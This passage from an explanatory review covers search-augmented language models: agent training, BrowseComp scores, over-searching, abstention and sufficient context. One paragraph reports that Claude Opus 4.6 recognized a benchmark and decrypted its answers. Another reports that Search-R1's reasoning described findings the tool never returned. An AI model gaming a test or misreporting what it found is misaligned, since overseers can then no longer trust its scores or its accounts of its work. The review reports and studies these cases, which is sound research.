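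Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one such system in *Search-R1*. The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information, and to put any search query between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. When the harness detects a complete query, it stops the model, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text. The model then continues. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and that the model should rethink. The run ends when the model answers or reaches its limit on actions.

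Training adjusts the model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a question, y is a complete run and r is the reward, which is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the original model π₀, and β sets its size. In the simpler of the two training methods that Jin and colleagues tried, the model generates several runs per question, and training compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two of five runs on the Kalai question end in "Pittsburgh". The average reward is 0.4, so the successful runs are 0.6 above it and the others are 0.4 below. Training makes the tokens of the successful runs more probable and those of the others less so.

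A run also includes the retrieved passages, which the search engine supplied. Adjusting the model to make their tokens more probable would not improve its searching, so Jin and colleagues excluded those tokens from the training calculation. This raised the average score on seven question-answering tests from 34.3% to 43.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters.

The same model scored 18.1% from memory and 30.4% with ordinary RAG, which searched once. It scored 27.6% after reinforcement learning without search, so training alone does not explain the 43.1%. The gain over ordinary RAG averaged 16 points on the four tests whose questions need several facts and 8 points on the other three, as one would expect if being able to search again made the difference. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B improved less, from 27.0% with RAG to 32.5%. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, used a similar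 method and also gave the model no reasoning steps to imitate.

The reward has two weaknesses. A run that finds nothing useful and ends in a lucky guess gets the same reward as one that finds the answer, and "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. Under the scoring rule from the argument for looking things up, this is the case L = 0, where guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. The reward also doesn't penalize searches, and the model made more of them as training went on.

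Training an agent on the live web is slow and expensive because a single run can need hundreds of searches. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the web with stored collections that included pages an agent was likely to look for. This cut the cost of searching during training from $4,548 to $17.52 and the waiting time per run from 186 seconds to 0.8. The resulting model has only 4 billion parameters but scored highest among open research agents on nine of ten tests. In tests on the live web, training with the stored collections worked as well as training with live searches.

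### Finding one fact and finding them all

Search agents have become very good at tracking down obscure facts. BrowseComp tests this with 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote hard questions with short, easily verified answers, and confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not answer them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

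The scores measure whole systems, and the harness can change them by several points. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents work together. A smaller model can partly make up for its size by taking more turns. AREX-2, which has 27 billion parameters, reached 84.0% when allowed up to 1,500 turns.

BrowseComp scores may also overstate how well agents search. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers leak onto the public web through papers, blog posts and software discussions, where an agent can find them. Anthropic also found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

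More importantly, each question has a single short answer, so an agent can stop once it has found and checked that answer. A lawyer looking for every relevant precedent has no such signal to stop. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on tasks that require finding every relevant item, using ten collections covering law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4% on F1, a measure that combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the agent listed. An agent that made no errors in its list would get this score by finding only about 47% of the correct items. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex harness rarely acknowledged that their lists might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection. Even if every item on such a list were correct, a reader could wrongly assume that the list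 was complete.

### Calculators, code and databases

Even a thorough search can't fix some errors, because no document contains the answer. For example, few web pages are likely to give the product of 48,317 and 6,829. A model that writes the digits from memory is predicting what a correct product would look like. With a calculator, it only has to write the request, and the program returns 329,956,793.

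Code extends this to anything a short program can work out. For example, one line of code can count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the task that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong. Code can also convert units, compare dates or add up a column of figures from a retrieved report. For the last task, the agent needs both search to find the figures and code to add them.

Databases help with questions about a whole collection. Suppose a library wants to know how many of its dissertations date from 2001. A retriever that returns the five best passages might find five of them, but it cannot count the rest. If the catalogue is a database with a field for the year, the model can write a query that counts every dissertation from 2001. This also avoids the limit on how many combinations of documents a single vector can distinguish, because the database checks the year field without using vectors. A database that is kept up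 to date can also provide facts that change from hour to hour, such as the number of copies on the shelf.

These tools carry out a request exactly as written, even if it is the wrong request. If the catalogue records both the year of a degree and the year the library acquired the dissertation, a query on the wrong field returns an exact count of the wrong dissertations. A calculator will multiply a drug dose by a patient's weight in pounds even when the formula calls for kilograms. The arithmetic is correct, which may make the error harder to spot. Tools reduce errors in calculation and counting, but the model still has to translate the question into the right request, and the data has to be accurate.

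### Whether to search

An agent has to decide when to search and when to stop. Mishra and colleagues treat stopping as an action, like retrieval, reasoning and the use of other tools. A search is wasted if the model can already answer correctly, and it may do harm if the question has no answer.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The answerable questions were matched to them for similar length and meaning. The researchers ran nine models with and without search, allowing up to ten Wikipedia searches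 per question, and had another model grade the responses.

Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of responses that correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these changes as +24.0% and −12.8%, which are relative to the starting values.

Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost 2.5 points on average and gained about 12.6 points on the answerable questions. The grading agreed with human judgements 84% of the time, so small differences deserve little weight. For most of these models, search was clearly worthwhile on balance. But the models were generally poor at recognizing unanswerable questions even without search, and searching did not help.

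Searching too much also wastes money. Xie and colleagues calculated the cost per correct response, counting each search as 500 generated tokens and each input token as a quarter of a generated one. Search doubled this cost, from 382 to 765 tokens. When they let o4-mini make more searches, accuracy rose sharply with the first search and stopped improving at about seven, but correct abstention kept falling up to the limit of 19.

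One explanation is that documents mostly record what people know. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup returns pages about football, which may contain names and scores, but seldom a page saying that nobody knows yet. The model may therefore treat the lack of an answer as a reason to search again. Models abstained correctly in about 90% of cases or more when the retrieved text consisted only of signs that a question was unanswerable, but in less than 20% when it contained only misleading support for an answer. The text may not have caused this difference, because questions that attract such signs may be easier to recognize as unanswerable. The effect was much smaller in a direct test. After the researchers added ten invented documents with such signs per question to the collection, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 53.8% across six models. These documents may have ranked too low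 in the search results to reach the models.

Telling the models that they could abstain worked better. It raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Xie and colleagues say that such measures do not fix a fundamental inability to search rationally. That may be too pessimistic, since one instruction more than made up for the average loss from searching. But even with the best of these prompts, the models answered more than a third of the questions that had no answer. The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

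### When an early mistake steers the search

A false statement early in a run can do more damage than one in the final answer, because every later step depends on it. When asked for Kalai's dissertation, Llama placed it at MIT. Suppose an agent wrote that down as a thought instead of looking it up. It would then search for MIT's location and find a reliable page placing it in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The agent would answer "Cambridge" and could cite that page, which is accurate but about the wrong university.

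Checking the sources one by one would not reveal this error, because the false statement has no source. Mishra and colleagues list this kind of compounding hallucination among the main risks of agents that retrieve in several steps. Uninformative search results had a similar effect in the ReAct experiments, where they often derailed the reasoning that followed, and PaLM had trouble recovering.

The risk grows with the length of the run unless the agent can correct itself. Suppose each step introduces a serious error with probability e, and the agent later notices and repairs a share r of these errors. A run of n steps then ends without an uncorrected error with probability

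(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If e is 5% and the agent repairs no errors, a ten-step run succeeds 60% of the time. If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, that rises to 90%. For a 100-step run to succeed 91.5% of the time, the agent would have to make fewer than one uncorrected error per thousand steps. The formula is crude, since errors are not independent and some do no harm, but it suggests that agents with high BrowseComp scores repair or avoid most of their mistakes.

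Such repairs are easier on BrowseComp than on many real questions because its answers are easy to verify. An agent that has followed a false lead can check its candidate answer against the details in the question, find that it does not fit, and start again. The question about Kalai has no such details, and "Cambridge" sounds as plausible as "Pittsburgh", so the agent would have to go back to the one statement it never looked up and search for where Kalai studied.

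## Which factual errors come from missing knowledge

Search can supply a fact, but a model that gives a false answer does not always lack one. At least four causes can produce the same kind of error:

| Cause | Example | What retrieval can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | The shelf mark of a dissertation in a library whose catalogue is not online | Supply it, if the search covers that catalogue |
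| The fact changed after training | The holder of a government post after an election | Supply the new name, if the collection is up to date |
| The model learned the fact but cannot recall it | The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club | Supply it, as if the model had never learned it |
| The model guessed when it could have abstained | Adam Kalai's birthday | Make the guess unnecessary, if the search succeeds |

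A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, yet fail to name the band when asked who played its first gig there (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*). A fact that a model has stored but cannot recall counts as missing from its parametric knowledge.

Guessing usually occurs alongside another cause of error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when Kalai was born. The model could not answer correctly because it didn't know the date, but that doesn't explain why it guessed instead of declining to answer.

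### Popular and obscure subjects

A language model's memory is least reliable on obscure subjects. The classic evidence is from Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022). *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a test that turns about 14,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions such as "In what city was X born?" The paper used the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often people discuss it online.

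GPT-3, the strongest model tested, answered 35% of the questions correctly from memory. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, while two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. Larger models were more accurate on popular subjects but hardly more accurate on obscure ones. Some correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name can hint at a nationality.

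Mallen and colleagues then added the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph to each prompt. With an embedding retriever called Contriever, GPT-3's answers divided as follows:

| | Correct with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of 7 points. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped but only 14% of those where it hurt, which suggests that most of the harm came from bad search results. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. With popular ones, GPT-3 was often right without it, so a misleading paragraph could do more harm.

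Mallen and colleagues therefore used a rule that searches only if the subject's page views fall below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. In the best version, GPT-3 used Contriever for obscure subjects and wrote its own background passage from memory for popular ones. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike. The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they needed retrieval for almost every question.

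Choosing between memory and search for each question can still improve a model's answers. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), a Llama model's answers to Natural Questions averaged 0.306 on one automatic quality score without retrieval and 0.345 with it. Picking the better of the two answers every time would have given 0.448. On another score, retrieval lowered the average from 0.439 to 0.329, while perfect choices would have raised it to 0.538. The scores for perfect choices are upper limits, since no real rule chooses perfectly.

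Obscure subjects are also hard for retrievers. *With Argus Eyes* notes that embedding models generalize mainly to names that were common in their training. According to *RPDR* (2026), when several obscure people are called John, a retriever may focus on "John" and overlook the small differences between their full names. BM25, which gives rare words more weight, did better than Contriever on the least popular subjects in PopQA.

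How a system divides its documents can matter even more. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested small models on questions about PopQA's obscure subjects. When the index stored each fact as a clean sentence, BM25's top result contained the answer for 98% of questions and the model answered 97% correctly, so even a small model can use an obscure fact if the search finds it. When the index stored longer chunks, as real systems usually do, BM25's top five results contained the answer for 80% of questions and the model answered 74% correctly. With embeddings instead of BM25, those figures fell to 49% and 41%.

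### Facts that models store but cannot recall

GPT-3's low score on obscure subjects suggested that it had stored too little knowledge. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models in two ways on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found a different problem in newer models.

To test whether a model had stored, or "encoded", a fact, the researchers gave the model the original Wikipedia text up to the answer. The model then had to continue the text or answer a question about it, without reasoning first. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to at least one of these tasks were correct. It counted as known only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the text. Two questions used the fact's original direction, such as where Oasis first played, and two reversed it.

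GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Letting the models reason before they answered, which the researchers call thinking, reduced the failures to 11–12%. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show how popularity affected recall:

| Wikipedia pages | Encoded | Recalled directly, of those encoded | Recalled with thinking, of those encoded |
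|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed 20% | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| Most viewed 20% | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |

Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. The text before the answer, typically about 100 words, may also help the model guess when encoding is tested. But popular and obscure facts went through the same tests, so the definitions do not explain why obscure facts were so much harder to recall. The results cover only Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training. Private records and specialist documents may be missing from the training data altogether.

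A retrieved passage can help in either case, because it contains the answer whether or not the model has stored it. Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from several answers. If models can recognize an answer they cannot produce, a passage that contains it may be enough.

Thinking can replace search only when the model has stored the fact, so it cannot reveal the result of an election held after training ended. In models designed for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Recovering stored facts may also explain why GPT-3 benefited from writing its own background passages.

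A subject's popularity is still useful for predicting what a model can recall, but less reliable for deciding when to search. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the reference facts about obscure subjects and 47% of those about popular ones. However, 69% of its statements about obscure subjects were correct, compared with 62% for popular ones, so searching only for obscure subjects would miss many of its errors. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the opposite pattern, with 37% of its statements correct for obscure subjects and 48% for popular ones.

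Retrieval narrows the gap in accuracy between obscure and famous subjects but doesn't close it. *ADAM* (2025) tested models on questions about people's lives. From memory, GPT-4 correctly answered about 65% of questions about little-known people and over 90% of those about famous people. With retrieval, most of the commercial models' scores rose above 95%, but questions about little-known people remained harder.

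Other subjects have shown much smaller gains. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions with fixed answers fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3% with retrieval, depending on the collection it searched. Models with about 70 billion parameters stayed within one or two points of their scores without retrieval. It is unclear from the scores alone whether these models had already learned the facts in training or the passages didn't settle the questions.

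### Why training encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because of how they learn from text and how developers grade them. Their argument about learning starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday from general knowledge if the date wasn't in its training text. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but another person's may appear only in an obituary.

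Alan Turing found how to estimate how often such unseen cases will come up. If 20% of the items in a sample appear exactly once, the chance that the next item will be new is about 20%. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once. A model that imitates that text well will state birthdays about as often as the text does. It will do so even for people whose birthdays it has never seen, and it will almost always get those wrong.

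Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized case in which each question has one random answer and the training text contains no errors. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probability the model gives a kind of text and how often that kind of text is valid. For birthdays, m is 364. With a billion examples and s = 20%, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point, so the error rate is at least 19% minus δ.

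A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids the bound, but it imitates the training text badly, so its δ is large. The standard training objective tends to keep δ small, so the bound applies mainly to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to be useful assistants. Hallucinations are not inevitable, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a system could answer some questions with a database and a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. The bound also does not cover recall failures, because it concerns facts that are missing from the training text.

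### Why grading rewards it

Further training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a test has 100 questions. Two models each know the answers to 60 and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One abstains when unsure, while the other always guesses. Their expected results are:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 1 point |
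|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the guesser wins by 8 points despite giving 32 false answers. With a penalty of one point per error, it loses by 24. Developers who choose models by their scores on right-or-wrong tests will favour guessing, even if nobody intends to. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for errors in these tests' instructions, instead of adding more tests specifically for hallucination.

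The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from test scores. In the experiment with GPT-5-mini, the model almost stopped abstaining when told that abstentions would earn nothing. This supports part of the argument, because the model responded to the stated scoring rule, but it does not prove that earlier tests had taught it to guess.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess, as the reward in *Search-R1* illustrates. A model's ability to find answers therefore doesn't show whether it will abstain when the retrieved text is insufficient.

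### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience measures how often models guess when they cannot search. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models have no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is again the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it can range from −100 to 100.

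In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, the published figures for two leading models imply the following approximate results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but guessed on most of the others. Gemini 4 Carbon gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers and had the highest main score of any model. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

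These scores are much better than those of a year earlier. In the first *AA-Omniscience* results, from 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that guessing is partly separate from missing knowledge, and that developers can reduce it without adding facts.

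A model with access to search can look up an answer instead of guessing if it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with search. But knowledge still helps with the search itself, since a model that misreads an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

### Short questions, with and without search

With search, language models can answer nearly all SimpleQA questions correctly. GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1%, close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions, and Fan and colleagues also cite 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview, a version of GPT-4o that searches the web. Without search, o4-mini answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, but because it is a different model, the gap is not due to search alone.

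Google's FACTS suite tests memory and search separately. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe 2,104 questions for memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, and 1,884 for search. All models use the same search engine. In these selected results, the remaining responses were abstentions:

| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: wrong | Search: correct | Search: wrong |
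|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 35% | 64% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 56% | 73% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 10% |

Some models with weak memory still did well with search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than half as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory questions but 9 points higher on the search questions. GPT-5 mini also scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, though it had the lowest memory score in the table.

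The two halves of the table do not show how much search improved each model, because the questions differ. For the memory part, Google kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer. For the search part, it removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and earlier Gemini models had failed to answer some of the remaining questions even with search.

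One group of FACTS questions allows a direct comparison. They replace a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of John Lennon in a question about his birthplace. Before the final selection, Cheng and colleagues tried these questions on Gemini models available at the time, which answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. This 8-point gain is close to GPT-3's 7-point gain on PopQA and far smaller than one might expect from the scores on SimpleQA.

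SimpleQA and FACTS also exclude questions whose answers are likely to change, so that the reference answers stay valid. They therefore leave out errors caused by outdated knowledge, which retrieval is best suited to fix. Search may help more on questions about current events than these tests indicate.

Short questions also make retrieval look better than it is. They usually name their subject, which gives the search engine something distinctive to match. One sentence in one document can be enough to answer the question, and the model only has to copy a name, date or number. Fan and colleagues note that such questions are easy to solve with retrieval because they have a single indisputable answer. To write a long answer with citations, a model must find support for many claims and report each one correctly.

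## When retrieved text is enough to answer the question

Retrieved text can closely match a question without answering it, as the list of Adam Kalai's later papers does. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this difference in a way that an evaluator can apply without knowing the right answer.

### A definition and its hard cases

Under the definition, a context (the text supplied with a question) is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in that context. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. The context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

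Sufficiency requires more than relevance, since a text can discuss the right person at length without answering the question. It also differs from entailment, which tests whether the text shows that a known answer A is correct. A text that entails A is always sufficient, but a sufficient text may support a different answer, for example because it describes another person with the same name.

Joren and colleagues illustrate the definition with these cases:

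| Question | Text | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother was born in New York. | No |
| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother is Alice. All of Alice's children were born in New York. | Yes |
| What sport does Mia play? | Mia from New York plays basketball. Mia from California plays volleyball. | Yes |
| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris. | No |
| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris. This weekend he took the train from Paris to Marseille. | Yes |

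A reader may combine facts from the text, as with Alice's children, but may not supply a connection that the text leaves out. Without the mention of the train to Marseille, Ali could live in Paris, Texas, rather than Paris, France.

Both examples contain an ambiguous name, "Mia" in one and "Paris" in the other, but only the text about Mia is sufficient. It gives a definite answer for each person the question could mean, so a careful reply can include both answers. The question about Ali is clear, but the text leaves the answer open. Even with sufficient context, a model could still answer "basketball" to someone who meant the Californian Mia.

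A text can also be sufficient when the answer it offers is false. For example, a catalogue entry with a misprinted year is sufficient for a question about the year. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a system answering a live question has no verified answer to compare with the text.

### Rating sufficiency automatically

To test whether a language model could apply the definition, the researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. They made the cases difficult, often by including text that mentioned a name from the question without answering it. Gemini 1.5 Pro was given instructions and one example, and before deciding it had to list and answer the smaller questions that would settle the matter, including any about hidden assumptions. It agreed with the labels in 93% of cases. An entailment model was right in 83% of cases, and checking whether the text contained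 the known answer worked in 81%, but both methods need the correct answer in advance.

The researchers then had Gemini rate three sets of test questions. It rated only 77.4% of cases sufficient in FreshQA, which comes with web pages that people chose to support the answers. In Musique, whose questions require two to four facts, the figure was 44.6%, even though the passages are part of the dataset. The share was similar for HotpotQA, with five retrieved passages per question. Raising the limit on the text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference, so length was not the main problem.

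### Correct answers from insufficient text

On Musique, the three strongest models in the study answered the following shares of questions correctly:

| Model | Sufficient text | Insufficient text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 40% |

The models failed on a sixth to a quarter of the questions even when the retrieved text was enough to answer them. Joren and colleagues report that when the text was not enough, the models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases across the three datasets.

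The researchers attribute most of these correct answers to the models' memory. But some remained after they removed questions the models could answer without any text, so the passages must sometimes help without being sufficient. One question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that knows the series can supply the missing role. Other correct answers were lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions, or cases where Gemini had wrongly labelled the text insufficient.

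How often models answer correctly from insufficient text depends heavily on the questions. In the 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient text, GPT-4o was right 23% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 10%. Always abstaining when the text is insufficient would therefore lose few correct answers on some questions and many on others.

### Less abstention with retrieval

When a search fails to settle a question, the fallback is to abstain. Retrieval made the models in the study less likely to do so:

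| Model (release date) | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decrease is desirable, because retrieval should replace "I don't know" with correct answers. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where many answers change over time and a model without search has good reason to abstain. Claude's 52% is also hard to reconcile with its accuracy scores, which imply that it answered between 51% and 64% of each dataset correctly. These figures are more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

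The harm comes from wrong answers to questions that the text does not settle. In the 52 hand-labelled cases, Gemini answered wrongly 40% of the time, Claude 37% and GPT-4o 15%. Joren and colleagues suggest that a model may become more confident when given any text. If so, the fallback is weakest after a search has returned related but inadequate text, which is when the system most needs it.

Retrieved text can also make a model abstain too often. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, took general-knowledge questions that Google's Gemma 3 27B could answer from memory and added a single document to each. The model abstained on 61.8% of the questions when the document was on a similar subject but did not help, and on 97.6% when the document was random. The base version of Gemma abstained on less than 5% in both cases. Current training methods can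 thus make a model much more likely to abstain, but not necessarily on the right questions.

How well a model uses retrieved text also depends heavily on its instructions. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked three-part questions and supplied text that often covered only one or two of the parts. Under the definition of sufficient context, such text is insufficient for the whole question, but a good reply would answer the covered parts and abstain on the rest. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence instructing it to answer only from the text and point out gaps reduced this to 0%. With the same instruction, Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, went from 90% to 6%, but also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the text did cover.

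This was a pilot with only 30 cases, and it counted claims as unsupported even if they were true. The instruction may also work less well with real search results. Mohammadi cites an earlier experiment in which telling small models to abstain worked when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

### When the answer is not in the collection

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested newer models on 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each question, they removed from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages everything that could answer it. The search tool still returned its five best matches, as search tools normally do, so a correct answer could come only from memory. The results were:

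| Model | Questions | Abstained | Wrong | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Natural Questions | 15.6% | 50.6% | 14.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HotpotQA | 40.7% | 48.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Natural Questions | 0.8% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | HotpotQA | 2.3% | 47.7% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Natural Questions | 0.4% | 52.9% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HotpotQA | 2.0% | 49.7% | 41.3% |

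The remaining runs ended without an answer. When Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did answer, they were right 37% to 50% of the time. With one point deducted per wrong answer, abstaining every time would have scored at least as well. The scoring matched answers by wording, so it somewhat overstated the errors.

The researchers then replaced the tool's passages with a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Averaged over Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, abstention rose from 24% to 84% and wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, abstention rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Search-R1, whose training gave "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong answers after these messages, its reasoning described findings that the tool had never returned.

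Sonnet and Opus responded better to a standing instruction to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence, which raised their average abstention to 17%. But on Natural Questions, the instruction lowered Opus 5.5's wrong answers only from 52.9% to 50.6%, while its correct answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. Nearly all the new abstentions replaced correct answers. The model had followed the instruction, since it had no supporting evidence for those answers either, but reducing errors requires abstaining on the answers most likely to be wrong.

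The messages in this experiment also required knowing which questions had no answer in the collection, which a real tool would have to work out. Chandradevan and colleagues built a simple detector based on the search scores, tuned to reject at most about 5% of answerable questions. In tests with the smaller Qwen3 model, it flagged only 16% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37% of those from HotpotQA. A strict language-model judge flagged 61% and 71%, but also rejected 28% and 36% of the answerable ones.

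### Answering selectively

The remedy that Joren and colleagues propose combines sufficiency with the model's own confidence:

1. The model gives its two most likely answers and estimates the probability that each is right. The system keeps the more likely answer and its probability, c.
2. A smaller model rates the text. The label u is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if it is not.
3. A formula fitted to questions with known answers combines the two into a score, such as s = 1/(1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁c + w₂u)), which estimates the chance that the answer is right. The fitting sets the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂.
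4. The system gives the answer if s is above a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise.

For open-weight models, the first step instead samples 20 answers and repeatedly asks the model whether each is correct.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, but usually makes those answers more accurate. Suppose that a model's answers to 100 questions fall into four groups:

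| Confidence | Text | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sufficient | 40 | 36 |
| Low | Sufficient | 20 | 14 |
| High | Insufficient | 20 | 10 |
| Low | Insufficient | 20 | 4 |

Answering every question gives 64% accuracy. If the system abstains on the last group, it answers 80 questions with 75% accuracy. If it also abstains on the third, it answers 60 with 83% accuracy. With confidence alone, it could not separate the first group from the third, and answering the 60 questions in those two groups would give 77%. Answering only the first group would give 90%.

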